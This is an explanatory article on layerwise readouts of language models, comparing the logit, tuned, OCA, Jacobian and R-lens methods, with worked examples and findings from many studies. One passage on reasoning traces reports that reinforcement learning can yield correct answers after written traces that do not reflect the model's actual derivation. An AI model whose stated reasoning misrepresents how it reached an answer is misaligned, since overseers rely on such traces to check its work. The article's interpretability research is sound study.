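# What intermediate layers predict while a language model reasons step by step

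## What does it mean to read a prediction from a middle layer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. The network is a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models, and a prediction normally comes out only at the top. Since 2020 researchers have also obtained readable predictions from partway up the stack by putting the numbers there through the model's own output step. Any method that does this is a *layerwise readout*. It produces a ranking of possible next words, called a *provisional prediction* because later layers may still change it. Interest in these readouts has grown since models began writing out long worked solutions before they answer, because the readouts might reveal working that the written solution leaves out.

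### From text to a next-token distribution

A model first splits its input into *tokens*. A token is a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a symbol. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The fixed list of all tokens a model can read or write is its vocabulary.

The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, this vector has 2,880 entries, and the model has 36 layers and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each layer computes something from the vector at a token's position and adds the result back to it. The running vector at each position is called the *residual stream*, and its value after a particular layer is the *hidden state* at that layer.

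A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, but only from earlier ones, never from text still to come. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Because both parts only ever add to the stream, the hidden state after layer *l* is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out in a form equivalent to this:

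h_l = h_0 + Σ (attention_k + MLP_k), for k = 1 to l

Here h_0 is the vector the model looked up at the start. A layer can erase what an earlier layer wrote only by adding something that cancels it.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the rescaled vector, entry by entry, and summing the products gives that token's score, or *logit*. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of these results, which makes the probabilities positive and sum to 1.

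A forward pass is one run through the stack. At every position in the text, it produces a probability distribution over the next token. To generate new text, the software uses only the distribution at the last position. It picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the input, and runs the model again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes.

### The logit lens

The residual stream has the same number of entries at every layer. Nothing in the arithmetic therefore prevents a researcher from applying the output step early, as *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) points out. Doing so is the *logit lens*:

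p_l = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

The term norm() is the model's own final normalisation. It belongs in the formula because training fitted W_U to normalised vectors, as *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) explains. Many papers leave it out when they write the formula.

In the sum above, the final hidden state equals h_l plus everything the later layers add. If they added nothing, the model's output would be exactly p_l. So the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make at layer *l* "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream", as *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) puts it. This is exact for a model cut short at layer *l*, but it needs more care as a description of the whole model, because the later layers do add something and ordinary training never required intermediate states to suit the output matrix W_U. A state can hold information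 that W_U turns into noise, a weakness that several later readout methods try to repair.

An invented example without normalisation shows the arithmetic. The text so far is "2x + 6 = 10, so 2x =", the vocabulary contains only "10", "4" and "x", and the residual stream has two entries. The hidden state at the last position is (1.0, 0.2) after a middle layer and (0.4, 1.6) after the final one.

| Token | Row of W_U | Middle score | Middle probability | Final score | Final probability |
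|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10" | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| "4" | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 0.91 |
| "x" | (−1, −1) | −1.2 | 0.03 | −2.0 | 0.005 |

At the middle layer, "10" has the highest score. This number already appears in the text, so attention could have copied it. The remaining layers add (−0.6, 1.4) to the state, which lowers the score of "10" by 1.2 and raises the score of "4", the computed number, by 2.8, so "4" ends up with the highest score. Normalisation would rescale each state before the multiplication. If it only divided the state by a single positive number, the order of the tokens would stay the same and only the gaps between their probabilities would change.

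Real models do something like this some of the time. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) gave GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers, prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". They used only numbers up to 520, which the model represents as single tokens, so that a readout could show the whole result. They applied the lens twice per layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. After attention, the first input number reached the top rank at some layer in 49% of prompts and the second in 45%, on average around layer 21. For larger sums, the correct result began to climb only around layers 35 to 40, with a last sharp rise at layer 44. Neither input number appeared among the top predictions after any MLP, so someone who read only the state at the end of each layer, as is usual, would have missed the copied numbers.

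### What nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The post is mainly about the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which has 48 layers, 1,600 entries in the residual stream and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It shows the top-ranked token at every second layer as the model reads part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract.

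The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. The next layers gave shallow guesses, words of the right part of speech or register, and the guesses then improved. nostalgebraist wrote that by the middle layers the model had usually formed a "pretty good guess", which the later layers refined. For instance, after "GPT-3, an aut", intermediate layers favoured "oreceptor", and later ones changed this to the correct "oregressive". The intermediate predictions converge on the model's final output, which can be wrong. After "model with 175", intermediate layers favoured "million" and the model finally predicted a comma, but the real text has "billion".

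Looking only at the top token hides part of this convergence. When nostalgebraist tracked the rank of the token the model eventually chose, that token was usually near the top by the middle layers, even where another token still ranked first. One of the exceptions was a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked far down until the last few layers. The phrase had already appeared in the input, so a token that rises late is not always hard to predict.

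The lens would return gibberish on a network that performed the same computation as GPT-2 but rotated its vectors at every layer, even though the network would lose no information. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why real models mostly avoid this. Each layer adds to the stream, so a layer that does little leaves the vector in the same coordinates. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. nostalgebraist presented this explanation as plausible, not proven, and found that it did not explain why the input token seemed to vanish from the readout almost immediately. After readers objected to the measure behind that claim, nostalgebraist softened it in an addendum, since input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of some 50,000.

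These observations came from a handful of passages inspected by eye, with no averages over a large body of text. According to the post, the lens extracts some of the information in the hidden states but probably not all of it. A notebook from 2021 extended the method to other models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Many people adopted the idea that a guess forms partway through the layers and then improves, and that each layer holds a belief about what comes next.

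### Reasoning models and their traces

GPT-2 only continued text. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have further trained to write a long worked solution before its answer. That solution is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes the trace as consisting of hypotheses, calculations, revisions and checks. Special markers usually separate it from the answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models write the trace and the answer into separate channels, so that an application can show users only the answer.

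Traces can be very long. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b writes more than 20,000 trace tokens per problem on average for AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The model has 24 layers, so applying the logit lens at every layer for every trace token would give about 480,000 rankings of the full vocabulary for a single problem.

The trace also lets the model spread a calculation too long for one forward pass over many passes. Each pass goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much work the model can do before it outputs a token. Once the model has written an intermediate result, every later pass can read that result as input, starting from layer 1.

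Training does not guarantee that the trace records how the model reached its answer, so the trace may not be a reliable check on the layers. Developers typically use reinforcement learning, which makes any trace that ends in a correct answer more likely. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that nothing in this procedure forces the written steps to be a valid derivation, so a correct answer can follow a faulty trace. The hidden states are therefore a separate source of evidence, which may or may not agree with the written steps.

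### Next token, step result, final answer

On ordinary text, the one obvious thing to look for in a middle layer is the next token. In a worked solution, there are at least three things to look for, and they often differ. An example is the full solution "2x + 6 = 10, so 2x = 4, so x = 2", assuming the model treats "2" and "x" as separate tokens.

| Text so far | Next token | Result of the current step | Final answer |
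|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 6 = 10, so | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2x + 6 = 10, so 2x = | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 2x + 6 = 10, so 2x = 4, so x = | 2 | 2 | 2 |

All three agree only in the last row. In the first row, a "2" at the top of a readout could be either the coefficient the model is about to write or the solution of the equation, and we can't tell which from the ranking alone.

Studies differ in which of the three they try to measure. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) apply the unembedding matrix to every layer at each token of a trace and compare the resulting distributions with the final one, so their measurements concern the next token. Baeumel and colleagues use the same kind of readout to find the result of a calculation, choosing prompts that stop right after the equals sign so that the result is the next token.

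The final answer is harder to read from a middle layer because it may be thousands of tokens ahead, so researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a chosen property from hidden states. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate small network for each layer and each target. The targets were the following tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. The answer had to fit into a single token, so they rewrote mathematics problems as multiple-choice questions. For these problems, the final-answer probe therefore predicts an option rather than the number itself.

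*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) shows that a hidden state can reveal far more about the candidate answer a model is about to name than about its final answer. The researchers had Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, solve logic puzzles in writing, each with several candidate answers. In 353 correct solutions, the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. The researchers took the hidden state at the token just before that wrong name and trained two probes of identical design on it. The probe for the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. The gap between the probes was about as wide at layers 20, 24 and 28 as at the last layer, 32, but neither target was readable at layer 16.

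If they had trained only one probe, and tested it only where the model was about to write the correct answer, its high score would have looked like evidence that the model had already decided. The result does not hold everywhere, though. Han and colleagues found the final answer easier to read than the next mention when they used Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, multiple-choice knowledge questions, and a probe that could draw on the whole trace so far. The model, task, positions and probe all changed between the two experiments, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. A claim that some layer "has the answer" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answer the readout was built to find.

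The word "belief" is also loose shorthand when applied to a middle layer. It means that a specified readout ranks a token or an answer first there. nostalgebraist kept the quotation marks when writing of what GPT "believes", while Boppana and colleagues used "model beliefs" without them in the subtitle of *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a study of probes for the final answer. Experiments that change the hidden state and observe the output can test whether the rest of the network relies on the readout's ranking, as one would expect of a belief.

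## How do the readout methods differ, and why do they disagree?

Layerwise readout methods differ in how they handle the layers between the hidden state and the output. The logit lens skips these layers, while later methods replace them with something simpler, such as a trained map or an average derivative. Different replacements can produce different token rankings from the same hidden state, so a claim about what a layer predicts depends partly on the method used.

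### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents information in the same coordinates as the last layer. GPT-2 meets this assumption well enough for nostalgebraist's tables to make sense, but several models released soon afterwards do not.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) documented failures of the logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model with 32 layers, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist had tried to fix the method by running the model's last layer before unembedding, but this helped only partly.

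Belrose and colleagues also checked whether the lens systematically favours some tokens. They averaged its distribution over many positions of text, did the same for the model's final distribution, and compared the two averages using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a target distribution p and an approximation q, this is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all tokens v

The divergence is zero when the distributions match, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. In the invented example with 2x + 6 = 10, the middle prediction diverges from the final one by about 2 bits. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averaged distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B, two models from one family, differ by only 0.0068 bits,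 although Pythia-12B is about 75 times larger.

This bias matters for the idea that each layer holds a belief. A rational agent cannot predict which way its beliefs will move next, because if it could, it would already have changed them. But someone who knows which tokens the logit lens gives too little probability can predict how its readings will change. Belrose and colleagues therefore concluded that the readings do not behave like a belief responding to new evidence.

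*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) applied the lens to a newer model, the 64-layer Qwen3.6-27B. Between layers 8 and 40, the lens's top token matched the token the model went on to write at no more than 9% of positions. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the prediction was missing at those layers or present but unreadable by the lens.

### The tuned lens

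Belrose and colleagues identified two likely causes of the failures. The later layers may add much the same vector to every state, and a readout that omits this vector feeds W_U an unfamiliar input. The directions also drift: the more layers separate two states, the less similar the patterns in which their entries vary together. The *tuned lens* corrects for both with a learned vector b_l and a learned matrix A_l for each layer:

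TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The model stays frozen during training. At the start, A_l is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and b_l is zero, so the tuned lens starts out as the logit lens. Each training step runs ordinary text through the model, computes the lens's distribution at each position, and adjusts A_l and b_l to reduce that distribution's KL divergence from the model's final distribution. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of lenses took less than an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

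"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the tuned lens with the logit lens by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a set of predictions is about the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity at every layer compared, in all sizes of Pythia and in GPT-NeoX-20B. It also had much less bias, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave sensible predictions well before layer 21.

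Changing the lens also changed some conclusions. Belrose and colleagues tested whether Pythia-12B needed more layers to settle on an answer for examples it had learned later in training. They correlated the layer after which the top answer stopped changing with the training step at which the model had learned the example. For QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on 8 of 11 tasks.

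A lens could imitate the model's output well while relying on different information than the model does. To test this, the researchers searched for the directions in the hidden state that mattered most to the lens, then erased each one in the running model by setting it to its average value. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, directions that mattered more to the lens also mattered more to the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found none that mattered only to the lens. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text. At every layer, the resulting change in the model's output was closer to the change in the tuned lens's readout than to the change in the logit lens's readout.

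### Can a trained lens run ahead of the model?

A map trained to imitate the final output may produce an answer that the model has not yet reached. In the invented equation example, the later layers add (−0.6, 1.4) to the middle state. If they added this same vector throughout the training text, the tuned lens would learn b = (−0.6, 1.4) and give "4" a probability of 0.91 at a layer where the logit lens still ranks "10" first.

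Belrose and colleagues reply that the tuned lens is trained on the model's own output, not on the correct answers, so training doesn't reward it for learning information the model lacks. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) supports this with an experiment that gave language models sequences from an artificial random process with known next-token probabilities. In early to middle layers, the tuned lens's predictions were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. Because the lens was not trained on the true probabilities, the better prediction must have been available inside the model, and later layers moved away from it.

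That reply addresses knowledge from outside the model, but not timing. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that a trained map could exploit directions that only predict which information later layers will add. For instance, a state might indicate that later layers will add a number without containing the number itself, and the map could fill in the one that usually appears there.

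The Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens uses ablation instead. From layer *l* on, it replaces the output of every attention layer at the last position with a constant vector that is the same for all texts. The later MLPs run as usual. The constants are trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's. Information moves between positions only through attention, so the last position receives no further context. If the output is still right, the context it needed had arrived by layer *l*.

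In GPT-2-XL, the OCA lens needs at most 76,800 trained parameters, compared with about 2.56 million for the tuned lens at a single layer. Its prediction loss, the gap from the full model's output, fell below 0.01 around layer 35 of 48, a level the tuned lens did not reach even at the last layer. The OCA lens also did better than the tuned lens at every layer on causal tests modelled on those of Belrose and colleagues. However, it still runs the later MLPs, so its readout at a given layer can include results that the model computes only in later layers. A correct readout therefore shows that the state contains enough information to determine the output, but not that the model has already computed it.

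### The Jacobian lens

The newest of the main methods is the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It ranks the words that a hidden state would, on average, make the model more likely to say, either now or later, and does not try to match the model's output.

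The method rests on derivatives. If we change one entry of a middle state very slightly, every entry of the final state changes a little in response. The Jacobian is the table of these responses: row i, column j gives the change in entry i of the final state per unit change in entry j of the middle state. Through attention, a change at position t can also affect later positions. The lens averages all of these tables:

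J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t, over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

JacobianLens_l(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_l h_l))

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from material like the model's training data. This gives one fixed matrix per layer, J_l, which replaces all the later layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that the logit lens is the special case in which J_l is the identity matrix. Gurnee and colleagues stopped at the second-to-last layer for Claude Sonnet 4.5, their main test model, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier.

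The method targets more than the next token because it averages over later positions t′ as well. A direction contributes to the average even if its only effect is to make "spider" more likely twenty tokens later. The lens is not built to predict what the model will actually write in a particular text.

The averaging serves to separate a general tendency to say a word from the use that one particular text makes of it. Suppose that a small change along one direction raises the score of "four" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The average effect is zero, and the direction disappears from the lens. A direction that raises the score by only 0.5, but does so everywhere, survives. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the strength of any direction v in the lens is a product of three factors:

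‖J_l v‖ = a(v) · ρ_position(v) · ρ_context(v)

a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final states. The two ρ factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how steady the effect is across later positions and across contexts. In the example, the inconsistent direction has a large a(v) but a ρ_context of zero. The lens therefore gives more weight to slow-changing content, such as the topic of a passage, than to content that changes from one word to the next. In four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the directions the lens ranks highest had steadier effects than random directions, both across later positions and across contexts.

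The drawback of this selectivity is that an average matrix need not resemble the Jacobian of any actual text, as Ostrow and colleagues point out. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average Jacobian would equal the best linear approximation of the later layers if hidden states followed a Gaussian distribution. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from Gaussian, with a few entries vastly larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include a correction for this in their analysis. In Qwen3-8B, the error from assuming a Gaussian distribution and the error from ignoring curvature both grew with distance from the output. Yan and colleagues got better readouts of intermediate concepts by averaging only over the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians.

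Wang and Reid's experiment on Qwen3.6-27B shows that averaging the Jacobian can remove much of the information about the output and still leave useful content. When they used an average Jacobian to carry states across 39 layers, the top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. Yet on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the top token was "Italy", which the prompt never mentions. A poor overall match to the output therefore doesn't prove that a J-lens readout is uninformative.

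The lens has other limits. It has one direction per vocabulary token, so a concept that takes several tokens shows up in pieces. For example, "photosynthesis" appeared as "phot". Long numbers have the same problem. The output is also an unordered list of words that doesn't show how they relate. The 25 or so lens directions that best reconstruct a state account for at most a tenth of its variance. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise.

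### Comparing lenses on the same prompts

The logit lens can reveal an intermediate step several layers later than the J-lens does. The article *J-Space* (2026) applies both to Gemma-3-4b, Google's small open 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens at first ranked ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a" highly. "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24, after which body parts such as "legs" and "claws" ranked highest.

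Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses more systematically. They assembled six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate word, which is neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. For a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, this word is "Mars". They checked how high each lens ranked the word at any layer. The Jacobian lens scored best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens did worst. On the planet question, it already ranked the answer, "red", first 38% of the way through the layers, which pushed "Mars" down the list.

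The lenses' directions also differ in how much they affect the answer. On questions with two reasoning steps, erasing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the model's output about twice as much as erasing either of the other lenses' directions for that word.

The researchers who built the J-lens also designed these tests, which measure how well a method finds what the J-lens was made to find. When they instead measured agreement with the next-token distribution, the ranking reversed, with the tuned lens doing best and the J-lens doing worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. These results are a reason to use the tuned lens to study how the next-token prediction develops, and to avoid it when studying unspoken intermediate steps.

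The comparison also gives some support to the worry about trained maps. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix A_l was close to the identity, and almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b_l. That constant is the same for every input, so the better scores there are little evidence of what the model had computed for a particular text. About 62% of the way through the model, the logit lens began to agree with the J-lens. In the last few layers, all three lenses converged on the next token.

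In some studies the choice of lens hardly matters. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for correct words that the open model Minerva-7B represents internally but does not output, counting a word as present if it ranks in the top ten in a middle layer. The J-lens found such words in 25 prompts and the logit lens in 21, and the word's rank differed in only 14 of 125 cases. The four extra prompts were near misses for the logit lens, with the word at rank 8 or 9 under the J-lens and between 17 and 21 under the logit lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that its conclusions changed little when tuned lenses replaced the logit lens in an exploratory check on 100 reading-comprehension prompts.

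Several lenses may all miss other kinds of content. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which researchers extract from examples of a task and add to the hidden state to make a model perform that task. A simplified tuned lens did not make the answers readable in these vectors. In the best of six models, it raised the share of relevant words among the top ten from 3.4% to 5.3%. This lens could only rescale each entry of the vector, so one with a full matrix might recover more.

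### Are the early layers empty or unreadable?

Gurnee and colleagues leave open why the J-lens gives noise in the early layers. These layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words, or they may hold such content but an average derivative taken across so many layers can't recover it.

A variant called the *R-lens* suggests that the method is at least partly responsible. It keeps the J-lens formula but computes the derivatives using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. These rules treat the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, replace the curved activation function in the MLP with a simple multiplication, and split the credit equally where two signals multiply each other. All three changes are meant to stop errors from building up as the calculation moves back through the layers.

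The developers tested both lenses on five kinds of prompt with known intermediate words, including two-step questions, misspelled words and rhymes. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models. In every larger model, it ranked the intermediate word in the top ten more often than the J-lens did. Its advantage was greatest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the largest model, with 284 billion parameters. In a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. The developers also erased the intermediate word's direction from the hidden states on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all models, this reduced accuracy more when the direction came from the R-lens.

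Early layers of large models therefore hold some readable content that the J-lens misses, though it may be fairly simple. The readout of "Japan" came from the token "sushi" itself, and a model could associate the two words before it starts working on the question. With the altered rules, the R-lens also no longer averages true derivatives, so the evidence that it shows causes comes from the erasure tests.

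The J-lens did worse than the logit lens in an independent replication on GPT-2. The experimenter fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 small on 30 text sequences, and later on 150, then compared how high each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers tested, and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead. The code passed two checks. With the identity matrix in place of J_l, it reproduced the logit lens exactly, and its derivatives matched direct measurements to within about one part in a million.

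The next-token result agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude, so it doesn't count against the lens's main purpose. The failure on later tokens is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens is designed to include future positions. Still, the experiment used small models and did not test unspoken intermediate words, where the J-lens is supposed to do better. In addition, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

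A readout can score well on rank by listing common tokens. In one follow-up test, the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_l, and the J-lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers. But across the 60 prompts, only nine different tokens ranked first, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

### One model under several lenses

Disagreements between lenses are especially easy to see in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model. Two opening layers process the input, four core layers run repeatedly, and two closing layers, called the coda, produce the output. With 16 rounds of the core, a state passes through 68 layers.

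Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave Huginn 100 short arithmetic questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and told it to answer without written working. They read each state with the logit lens and with a *coda lens*, which runs the state through the two closing layers before the unembedding step. These are the top five tokens from two of the states:

| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
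|---|---|---|
| After the first core layer | "5", "3", "1", "answer", "None" | "answer", "answers", "tru", "clarification", "spa" |
| After the fourth core layer | "inc", "unity", "friendships", "igne", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

The numbers seem to vanish at the end of every round with the logit lens, but with the coda lens they appear only at that point. The coda lens is probably the better guide after the fourth core layer, because the coda normally receives its input from there. When applied after the first core layer, the coda lens gives the coda a kind of state it doesn't normally receive.

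Even the same lens can give inconsistent results across studies. On eight chat prompts, Wang and Reid found that the logit lens assigned slightly more probability to the model's actual next token after the fourth core layer than after the other three. Their prompts, positions and measures differ from those of Lu and colleagues, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

Wang and Reid also fitted several Jacobian lenses to Huginn, each leading to the end of a different round. They compared these with the usual lens, which leads to the final output, on a single run of the model with the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" ranked first in rounds 2 and 3 with the lens for round 4, in round 7 with the lens for round 8, and in rounds 10 and 11 with the lens for round 12. With the usual lens, it ranked first only in rounds 14 and 15.

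The other lenses show that "Tokyo" was available in Huginn from round 2 or 3 onward. With only the usual lens, Huginn would seem to find the answer near the end, because each lens can read back only one or two rounds from its target. This limited range also distorted a broader count of readable concepts. With four lenses, the number of concepts seemed to grow from round to round, but when Wang and Reid fitted a lens for every round, the number stayed roughly level through the middle of the model.

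Average Jacobians also weakened with distance in the standard model tested, although individual concepts could persist much longer. A word that rises late in a J-lens readout may therefore have formed late, or it may have formed earlier, when the lens could not yet detect it.

### The methods side by side

| Method | What stands in for the later layers | What it needs | What it can miss or distort |
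|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing; it assumes the final layer's coordinates | The model's weights | Content that earlier layers store along other directions |
| Tuned lens | A trained matrix and constant for each layer | Text and a short training run | Intermediate steps, which guesses at the output can crowd out |
| OCA lens | The model's own MLPs, with constant attention outputs | Text and training of the constants | When the MLPs compute a result, since it runs them all |
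| Jacobian lens | An average derivative for each layer | Derivatives over many texts, a thousand by default | Multi-token concepts, effects specific to one context, early layers |
| R-lens | An average derivative computed with altered rules | The same, plus changes to the derivative code | Multi-token concepts and the true size of effects |

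## Do the layers hold a guess at the next token, or something else?

There are two main accounts of what the intermediate layers hold. In the first, each layer holds a guess at the next token, and later layers refine the crude guesses of earlier ones. nostalgebraist suggested this after looking at a few passages, and other researchers have since measured it with the tuned lens. In the second, which is based on the Jacobian lens, the middle layers hold concepts the model is using, and the next token becomes dominant only near the final layer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", if the first account is right, we would expect to find an early version of "8" in the middle layers. If the second is right, we would expect to find "spider".

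### Common words come first

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues call the first account "guess-then-refine" in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (October 2025, revised March 2026). They studied four open models: GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B. They cut off paragraphs from English Wikipedia at random points, had each model predict the next token, and used the tuned lens to record the top-ranked token after every layer. They then sorted these tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text.

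In Pythia-6.9B, one of these ten tokens ranked first in more than 75% of cases after layer 1, but in only 33% of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the 1,000 most common ranked first in about 10% of cases in the early layers and roughly four times as often in the final layer. The other three models showed a similar trend.

In early layers, most top-ranked tokens differed from the model's final prediction. Gupta and colleagues call the percentage that differ a layer's flip rate. After layer 1 of Pythia-6.9B, the flip rate was about 80% when the top-ranked token was one of the ten most common tokens, and close to 100% when it was a rare one. Flip rates fell with depth.

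Gupta and colleagues suggest that early layers favor common tokens because they lack information. After only one or two attention steps, a state contains little about the rest of the text, and earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge in the middle MLPs. Someone guessing the next word of an unseen text would do best to pick a common one, and the researchers argue that training pushes the model towards the same strategy.

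### Is a common word a guess about this text?

The same figures could come from the lens instead of the model. Suppose that an early state contained no information about the text at all. The tuned lens could then do no better than return one fixed distribution q for every input, and its training would choose the q that is closest on average to the model's final distributions p:

average of D(p ‖ q) = constant − Σ p̄(v) · log q(v), summed over all tokens v

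Here p̄(v) is the average probability the model gives token v over many texts. The sum is lowest when q equals p̄. The lens would therefore return the model's average prediction and rank the same common word first every time, even though the state contained no guess. "The" makes up only 4% to 5% of the corpus, but a probability of 5% is enough to rank first if every other word is less likely.

Gupta and colleagues checked the tuned lens for bias in two ways. First, they averaged the probability of each token over many texts and found that the lens's averages matched those of the final layer, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. This shows that the tuned lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. But a lens applied to a state with no information about the text would also pass this test, since it would return the average.

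Second, they retrained the lens so that "the" counted only a thousandth as much as before. That token was still the second most frequent top-ranked token in the early layers, so the extra weight that common tokens get in training does not explain the result. The researchers also argue that a flaw in the training method would affect all layers alike, since they train each layer's map in the same way. This argument is weaker because a trained map falls back on the average only where the state contains little useful information, so the flaw would also fade with depth.

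Neither check removes the lens's constant b_l, which accounts for almost all of the lens's early-layer advantage in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Gupta and colleagues use the logit lens, their early-layer result reverses, and tokens outside the thousand most common dominate the first layers. They attribute this to the logit lens failing at that depth. Tens of thousands of tokens fall outside the top thousand, so a noisy readout would usually produce one of them.

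In Pythia-6.9B, the early readout probably depends on the input to some degree. A lens that always returned the same token would match the final prediction only as often as the model predicts that token. The ten most common tokens together account for 33% of final predictions, so any single one probably accounts for much less than the roughly 20% of early guesses that match the final prediction. The extra accuracy most likely comes from the last input token, because the state after layer 1 contains little else. For example, "the" often follows "of". An early readout of this kind is a guess about what tends to follow a particular word, based on little information about the rest of the passage.

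### Gathering the options, then choosing

The evidence for guess-then-refine is stronger in later layers. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples followed by a question, using four tasks with a fixed set of answers. Two of the tasks were MMLU, which has exam questions with options A to D, and SST, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative. The permitted answers rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, and the choice between them came later. On the exam questions, the leading option in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the film reviews, "positive" was ahead on average until the last layer.

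The researchers confirmed part of this without a lens, using activation patching, which replaces a hidden state in one run with a state from another. They copied the state at the answer position from a run where Pythia-6.9B was labelling a review into the same layer of a run where it was answering an exam question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D, because the remaining attention layers could still bring in the options from the exam question. When they patched a later layer, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative".

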